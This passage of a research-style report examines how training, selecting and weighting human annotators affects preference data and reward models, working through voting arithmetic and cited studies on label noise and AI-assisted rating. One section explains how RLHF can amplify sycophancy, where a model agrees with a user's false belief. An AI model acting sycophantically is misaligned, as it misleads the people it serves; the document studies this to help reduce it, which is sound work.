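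The evidence on ordinary tiredness is mixed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected it, and Markiewicz and colleagues cite a study of hate-speech labelling in which people agreed less with their own earlier labels over time. But Liu and colleagues found that workers who started accurately generally stayed accurate through sessions of up to 200 sentences. Those workers had short, clearly defined tasks and could stop at any time, so they may not represent people on a full shift.

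If a developer tests evaluators only once, some of the lowest scorers will be capable people at the end of a bad week. Their scores will recover without training, which adds to regression to the mean. A day's training could even appear to work only because it gives them a day away from the material. To rule that out, the developer could randomly assign half of the low scorers to the course and the other half to a day of easier work.

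A developer could also run a simple experiment to find out whether an annotator's mistakes come from fatigue or a lack of skill. Each annotator answers two matched sets of test questions, one after a break and one at the end of a shift, in random order and on different days. An annotator who scores 80% rested and 65% tired needs shorter shifts, while one who scores 65% both times may need teaching.

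### Low scores that training cannot fix

Training may not improve a low-scoring annotator's labels, even if the annotator is rested. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They identified five sources of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. All five can look the same in the data, as a label that differs from the expected one, but they need different remedies.

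Annotators can disagree with a developer about which of two answers is better for reasons that training won't fix. A lesson on checking dates might help an annotator who overlooked a wrong date. But if an annotator doesn't know whether "better" means more accurate or easier to read, the developer should rewrite the instructions. Training would also be wasted on an annotator who has to judge a claim about a private meeting that nobody can check, or one who simply prefers a plain style. Another annotator may have noticed that an answer is insulting in a dialect the developer doesn't speak, and training could teach that annotator to keep quiet.

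Whether a disagreement counts as a mistake also depends on why the developer is asking annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them. They may stand in for the developer, making the judgments it would make itself if it had time. They may provide evidence about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own to decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the people it will affect.

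Training suits the first of these roles, since the developer can define the right answer. It also suits annotators who provide evidence about facts. If annotators are meant to show what the public thinks, training them to agree with the developer destroys the information the developer wants. If they serve as representatives, such training is closer to telling a jury what to decide. Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and treating each according to its purpose. A developer could then train everyone to check the facts in an answer without trying to change their views on its tone.

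### When training does follow skill

None of these studies trained the lowest-scoring annotators and then measured the feedback they produced. The closest, *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024), describes a system that trains crowd workers in rounds but drops the weaker half after each one. In each round, workers answer questions and then see the correct answers.

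Each round has the same number of training questions, so the workers who remain get more questions each as others are eliminated. With 80 workers and 240 questions a round, everyone gets three questions in the first round. The best 40 then get six each, and the best 20 get twelve each. Those 20 have each had 21 training questions in total, while the weakest 40 have each had three.

Sun and colleagues report that their system picked better workers than the methods they compared it with, on two real datasets and on simulated ones. They wanted to find good workers as cheaply as possible, so their experiments don't show what the same training would have done for the people they dropped.

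Besides current scores, their system estimates how quickly each person is learning and uses their record on earlier tasks to predict how they will do on the new one. Someone who can't tell a petunia from other flowers at the start, but improves with each answer, can stay in after a round in which a single test would have ruled them out. Targeted training needs a forecast of who will gain from more of it, and scoring people's progress comes closer to that than a single accuracy score does.

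## How one annotator's improvement changes the data and the model

Sun and colleagues' system gives the most training to the annotators who already judge best. That can be a sensible use of a budget even if weak annotators would improve just as much, because a ten-point gain in accuracy can be more useful from one annotator than from another. The difference depends on how the developer combines the annotators' labels and whether their mistakes are random.

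### Three annotators who vote

Suppose three annotators label every pair of answers, and the developer goes with the majority. One is right 60% of the time and the other two 80%, and they make their mistakes independently. If their accuracies are a, b and c, the majority is right with probability

ab + ac + bc − 2abc

| Change | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| Raise the weak annotator from 60% to 70% | 86.4% |
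| Raise one strong annotator from 80% to 90% | 87.6% |
| Replace the weak annotator with another at 80% | 89.6% |

One annotator's vote changes the majority label only when the other two disagree. The two strong annotators disagree on 32% of pairs, so raising the weak annotator's accuracy by ten points makes the majority label 3.2 points more accurate. A strong annotator and the weak one disagree on 44% of pairs, so raising the other strong annotator's accuracy by ten points adds 4.4 points. Replacing the weak annotator helps most only because the replacement is twenty points more accurate, and a course that brought the weak annotator up to 80% would help just as much.

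By the same arithmetic, the weak annotator has to gain about 14 points to match a strong annotator's gain of 10. The larger gain may be easier to achieve, because going from 60% to 74% means eliminating about a third of their mistakes, while going from 80% to 90% means eliminating half.

Weighting the votes can work better than taking a simple majority. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, point out that someone who knows how accurate each worker is should weight the votes accordingly. The right weight is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the person's accuracy. In the original panel, this gives the same results as a simple majority. But once a strong annotator reaches 90% accuracy, that person's vote weighs 2.2, more than the other two combined, at 1.8. The developer should then follow the best annotator every time and be right on 90%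 of pairs, slightly better than replacing the weak annotator. The other two could label other data instead.

### One label per pair

A developer can also collect a single label for each pair and let the reward model average over thousands of similar pairs. Suppose that, for some kind of question, the clearer answer really is better 60% of the time. An annotator who makes random mistakes will pick the clearer answer with probability

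0.5 + 0.1 × (2p − 1)

An annotator who is 80% accurate picks the clearer answer 56% of the time, and one who is 60% accurate picks it 52% of the time. The second annotator's lean towards clear answers is a third of the size, 2 percentage points above an even split instead of 6. Detecting it takes nine times as many labels, because chance error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels.

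The information in a label is therefore proportional to (2p − 1)², where p is the annotator's accuracy. This value is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.16 at 70%, 0.36 at 80% and 0.64 at 90%. Ten more points of accuracy add 0.12 for a weak annotator who starts at 60%, and 0.28 for a strong one who starts at 80%.

Karger and colleagues measure a crowd's "collective quality" by the average of this quantity, and prove that the number of labels needed per item is inversely proportional to it. If half of a crowd is always right and the other half guesses, the average is 0.5. If everybody is right 75% of the time, it is 0.25. Both crowds have the same average accuracy, but the first needs roughly half as many labels.

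To get that benefit, however, the developer has to know or work out how accurate each annotator is. The table shows the information per label for a pool in which half the annotators start at 60% accuracy and half at 80%, all doing the same amount of work. A score of 1 would mean that every label was right. When all labels count equally, the score is the square of the average of 2p − 1, where p is an annotator's accuracy. When the developer weights labels by accuracy, the score is the average of (2p − 1)².

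| What the developer does | All labels count equally | Labels weighted by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trains nobody | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Raises the weak half to 70% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Raises the strong half to 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Discards the weak half's labels | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Gives all the work to the strong half | 0.36 | 0.36 |

If a developer gives all labels equal weight when training the reward model, a ten-point gain in accuracy helps equally in either half of the annotators. Improving the strong half helps more only if the labels are weighted, and then the weak half would have to rise from 60% to about 78% to match a ten-point gain in the strong half. Discarding the weak half's labels also works better than counting them equally, so a developer who doesn't use weights may be paying for labels that make the data worse.

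A gain of 18 points is plausible when annotators do poorly because they have never heard of a rule, as with the crowd workers who assumed that anyone working in Chicago lived there. It is much less plausible when they do poorly because they don't understand a subject such as tax law.

### Errors that annotators share

This changes if the mistakes are systematic. Suppose all three annotators on a panel favour long answers, so that when the shorter answer is better, each of them is right only 30% of the time. Majority voting then lowers accuracy on those pairs to 22%. If a course raises one annotator's accuracy on them to 90%, the majority is still wrong more than half the time, because the other two can outvote the improved annotator. If the course raises all three to 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time.

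A reward model can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong tendency in the finished model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens with sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief. There is some evidence that annotators encourage sycophancy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference data in which annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

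In a simplified version of the mathematics, every answer either agrees with the false belief or corrects it, and nothing else affects the reward. If annotators prefer the agreeing answer in a share s of comparisons, then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (s / (1 − s))^β

where β is how hard the training pushes the model towards high rewards. The table shows what happens to a model that agrees 30% of the time before training, with β at 10 and ten annotators who do equal amounts of work.

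| Annotators | Labels favouring agreement | Model agrees after training |
|---|---|---|
| All ten choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time | 55% | 76% |
| Same, but a course brings one of them down to 45% | 54% | 68% |
| Same, but a course brings all ten down to 45% | 45% | 5% |
| Nine choose it 50% of the time, one always does | 55% | 76% |
| Same, but a course brings the last one down to 50% | 50% | 30% |

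The first and fourth pools produce the same share of agreeing labels and the same sycophantic model. Training one person barely helps in the first pool, where the developer has to train everyone, but it removes the problem completely in the fourth. The fourth pool is the best case for targeted training, and the person to train is the one with the lopsided habit, who may not be the least accurate.

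In real models, the effect is less uniform. Shapira and colleagues show that it almost disappears when a model is already very likely to give one particular response, and that a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. But in their experiments, gaps in reward between agreeing and correcting were common, and they shifted behaviour in every configuration tested. They also propose subtracting a calculated penalty from the reward for agreeing, a remedy that involves no annotators. It works for a bias the developer knows about and can detect in an answer.

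### Do better labels make better models?

Most of the direct evidence comes from a different kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks each of the model's answers against a stored solution or a set of tests, and rewards the ones that pass. The stored solutions are the labels, so this evidence is about errors in those solutions and only indirectly about preferences.

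Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when the checker makes mistakes. They found that everything turns on

J = share of right answers rewarded − share of wrong answers rewarded

For a checker that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, J is again 2p − 1. If J is positive, the model eventually learns as much as it would from a perfect checker, but more slowly. If J is negative, the model gets steadily worse. The researchers trained a small model to write Python code and added artificial errors to the rewards. As predicted, the model improved when J was above about 0 and got worse when J was below that.

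This suggests that a developer can make up for random mistakes with more training. Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier researchers had reported that models learned mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones, but at least 16% of those "wrong" answers were actually right. After those were removed, a model trained on wrong answers was 8% to 10% less accurate than one trained on correct answers. When only a tenth of the answers were wrong, the model was 1.5% less accurate.

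The researchers also tested real mistakes made by people. In a sample of 600 questions with matching database queries, they found and corrected faults in 62%. Five models trained on the original sample were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one. An algorithm designed to compensate for wrong labels did not reliably help.

The two results are compatible because Rad's checker makes mistakes at random, while a wrong answer key repeats the same mistake. Every time the model attempts that question, it gets no reward for the right answer and some reward for the wrong one, so J is negative for that question. An annotator who misunderstands a guideline is more like the answer key, and one who sometimes clicks the wrong box is more like Rad's checker.

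A medical study shows how much fixing repeated errors can achieve. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined a benchmark in which a model has to calculate risk scores from patient notes. An older AI system had helped to produce the answers, and at least 27% of those in the test set were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Some errors came from faulty scripts, including one that counted part of a coma score twice and could repeat the error from patient to patient.

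The researchers had five copies of a newer model recalculate each answer independently and generally kept a result only if at least four agreed. They then trained two copies of a small language model on the same 4,593 questions, one with the old answers and one with the new. Doctors worked out their own answers to 50 test questions.

| Test | Trained on old labels | Trained on new labels |
|---|---|---|
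| 50 questions answered by doctors | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 questions, marked against the new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies scored 28% on the doctors' questions before training. The 13.5-point gap overstates the usual benefit, because the researchers chose those 50 questions from the ones where the old and new labels disagreed most. The second test is broader, but it favours the model trained on new labels, because the same process produced the test's answer key. The advantage on related medical tests was only about one point. The exact size of the effect is uncertain with a single small model and 50 questions, but there is little doubt that it exists. Nobody trained a human annotator in this study, so it measures the benefit of better labels but doesn't show how to get them from people.

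### When more agreement did not help

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. For *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the label. The researchers then trained the figure on 100 pairs at a time, choosing the pairs people agreed on most, the pairs they agreed on least, or a random set. A score of 1 means the figure did as well as one trained on the task's official reward.

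| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| A random set | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Those with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Choosing the pairs with the most agreement did worse than choosing at random on two of the three tasks. On the third, the difference was within the usual variation between runs.

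This does not contradict the medical study, because Ye and colleagues changed only the labels, while Metcalf and colleagues changed only the questions. With fifty voters, a label can be right even when many of them disagree. If each person is right only 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about nine times in ten. Throwing out the pairs that divided people therefore removes many correct labels and leaves the easy pairs, from which a reward model can learn less about close calls.

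The same experiment shows that a label can be useful without matching the official answer. After the first round of feedback, the figures trained by people did better on all three tasks than figures trained by a program that always chose the clip with the higher official score. The researchers attributed this to people calling some pairs a tie, which the program never did. A course that taught annotators always to pick a winner might raise their measured accuracy but lose this information.

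### Selecting annotators and weighting their labels

A developer who knows which annotators judge well can give them more of the work or give their labels more weight. In the pool described earlier, either change raised the information per label without training anyone. Karger and colleagues assumed that workers come and go and cannot be traced, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so their method estimates a worker's accuracy by comparing their answers with other workers' answers to the same questions. A company with regular annotators can instead test them and record the results.

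Treating agreement as accuracy is dangerous. Karger and colleagues mention that the truth could be defined as whatever most of the crowd believes. That definition works for counting the people in a photograph but not for judging offence. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators recognise an expression as an insult in their dialect and reject the answers that contain it, while the other 80 see nothing wrong. On those pairs of answers, each of the 20 agrees with only 19 of the other 99 annotators. A system that treated this 19% as their accuracy would give their votes a weight of −1.4, so it would count them in favour of the answers they had rejected.

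Most systems would estimate accuracy over many kinds of question, which would shrink these people's weight rather than reverse it, but they would still lose influence on the one subject where they know more than everyone else. In Ghafouri and colleagues' simulation, dropping the less consistent annotators changed many verdicts on what was harmful, so such filtering may change a standard considerably. It is safer to estimate accuracy only from factual questions with known answers, and to use the resulting weights only for factual judgements.

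Another option is to weight feedback by confidence. AISI distinguishes between giving less weight to choices a person is unsure about and giving less weight to people whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. The first would probably preserve minority views better, because the judgment of someone who is certain that an expression is insulting would still count fully.

### Better information and tools for everyone

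People also judge better when they have more information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of preference labels and tests which part of the procedure for human annotators mattered most. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. Each model's score is its average over several standard tests of reward models.

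| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before these labels | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and how to judge it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full procedure, with search engines, AI assistants and code execution | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the annotators started, the researchers checked that the three sets of pairs produced similar reward models. The scores differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could easily be due to the choice of pairs, and the gain from the notes is not much more reliable. The gain from the full procedure is well above 0.6 points. Practice could have contributed if the annotators worked through the conditions in this order. The procedure also added both detailed rules and tools, so it is unclear which produced the gain.

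The procedure was for annotators to search for any fact they were checking and to have an AI run any code they were judging, so nobody had to identify the weak annotators or teach them anything. An annotator who can't tell whether a program works needs either a programming course or a tool that runs the program. The tool is much cheaper, and its benefit doesn't wear off after six months.

Tools can create shared errors, though. If an AI writes a note that wrongly calls for a brief answer to some question, every annotator who reads it may make the same mistake. To limit this, the Skywork project forbade annotators to rely entirely on an AI and made them responsible for the final choice. People did add something that the AI judges lacked. In a separate comparison, filtering new data with AI judges alone improved the score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it 2.3 points above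 the starting model. Current AI judges are better than the ones the researchers used, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Sending people the items where they add most

Even when an AI judges better than people on average, people may do better on cases that are hard for the AI. Bridgers and colleagues tested this by asking raters whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, individual raters 75.1%, and the majority vote of several raters 80.6%.

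The checker produced up to 50 verdicts on each sentence, and the researchers took the share that agreed as its confidence. They sent the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less to people. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so

combined accuracy = 87.7% + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%

The researchers picked a confidence threshold that did especially well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be slightly smaller.

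They also tried nine kinds of AI assistance for the raters. Only one clearly helped on the hard sentences, which was showing raters the web searches and the quotations the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. Raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Also showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but led them to accept its wrong verdicts, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

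With raters who saw only the evidence, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice could explain part of the improvement from 89.3%, because many of these raters may have taken part in the earlier rounds. By a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. At that point the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. This resembles the expertise reversal effect and suggests that a developer might give assistance to weak raters and withhold it from strong ones. But the researchers compared the same pool at different times, not weak and strong raters at the same time, and some weaker raters may have left in between.

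The later round also shows how little one annotator's improvement can matter under this arrangement. Individual raters had become 7.6 points more accurate, a larger gain than most of the courses for journal reviewers or crowd workers achieved, yet the combined accuracy without assistance rose by only one point, from 89.3% to 90.3%. Having fewer votes per sentence held it back a little, but the main reason is that people were labelling only 15% of the sentences. Their accuracy on that 15% is what matters, so a developer who wanted to train them should test them on sentences that are hard for the AI, where someone with a low overall score might be among the best.

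A similar method works for preference labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label a whole dataset, then trained a reward model on those labels. A label was likely to be wrong if the reward model ranked the two answers the other way or scored them almost equally, so they had people label a selection of those pairs. They repeated the process several times. On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%.

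They then trained language models on the data and had another AI compare the answers with those of a baseline model.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus people on 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus people on 6–7% of pairs chosen by the method | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

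The choice of pairs made a bigger difference than the number of human labels. People labelled the same number of pairs in the second and third rows, yet the method in the third row did better than labelling every pair by hand. Xu and colleagues attribute that to their method leaving out noisy labels, which human datasets also contain.

The method can wrongly reverse labels that reflect unusual but legitimate preferences. When a label strongly contradicts the pattern the reward model has learned, the system treats it as a mistake and reverses it without human review. That is usually right for a factual error. But if the reward model has learned to prefer gentle answers, the system would also reverse a correct label favoring a blunt answer that a user in danger needed to hear. A developer could guard against this by having people review a random sample of the labels due for reversal, including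 annotators from the groups whose views the learned pattern is most likely to miss.
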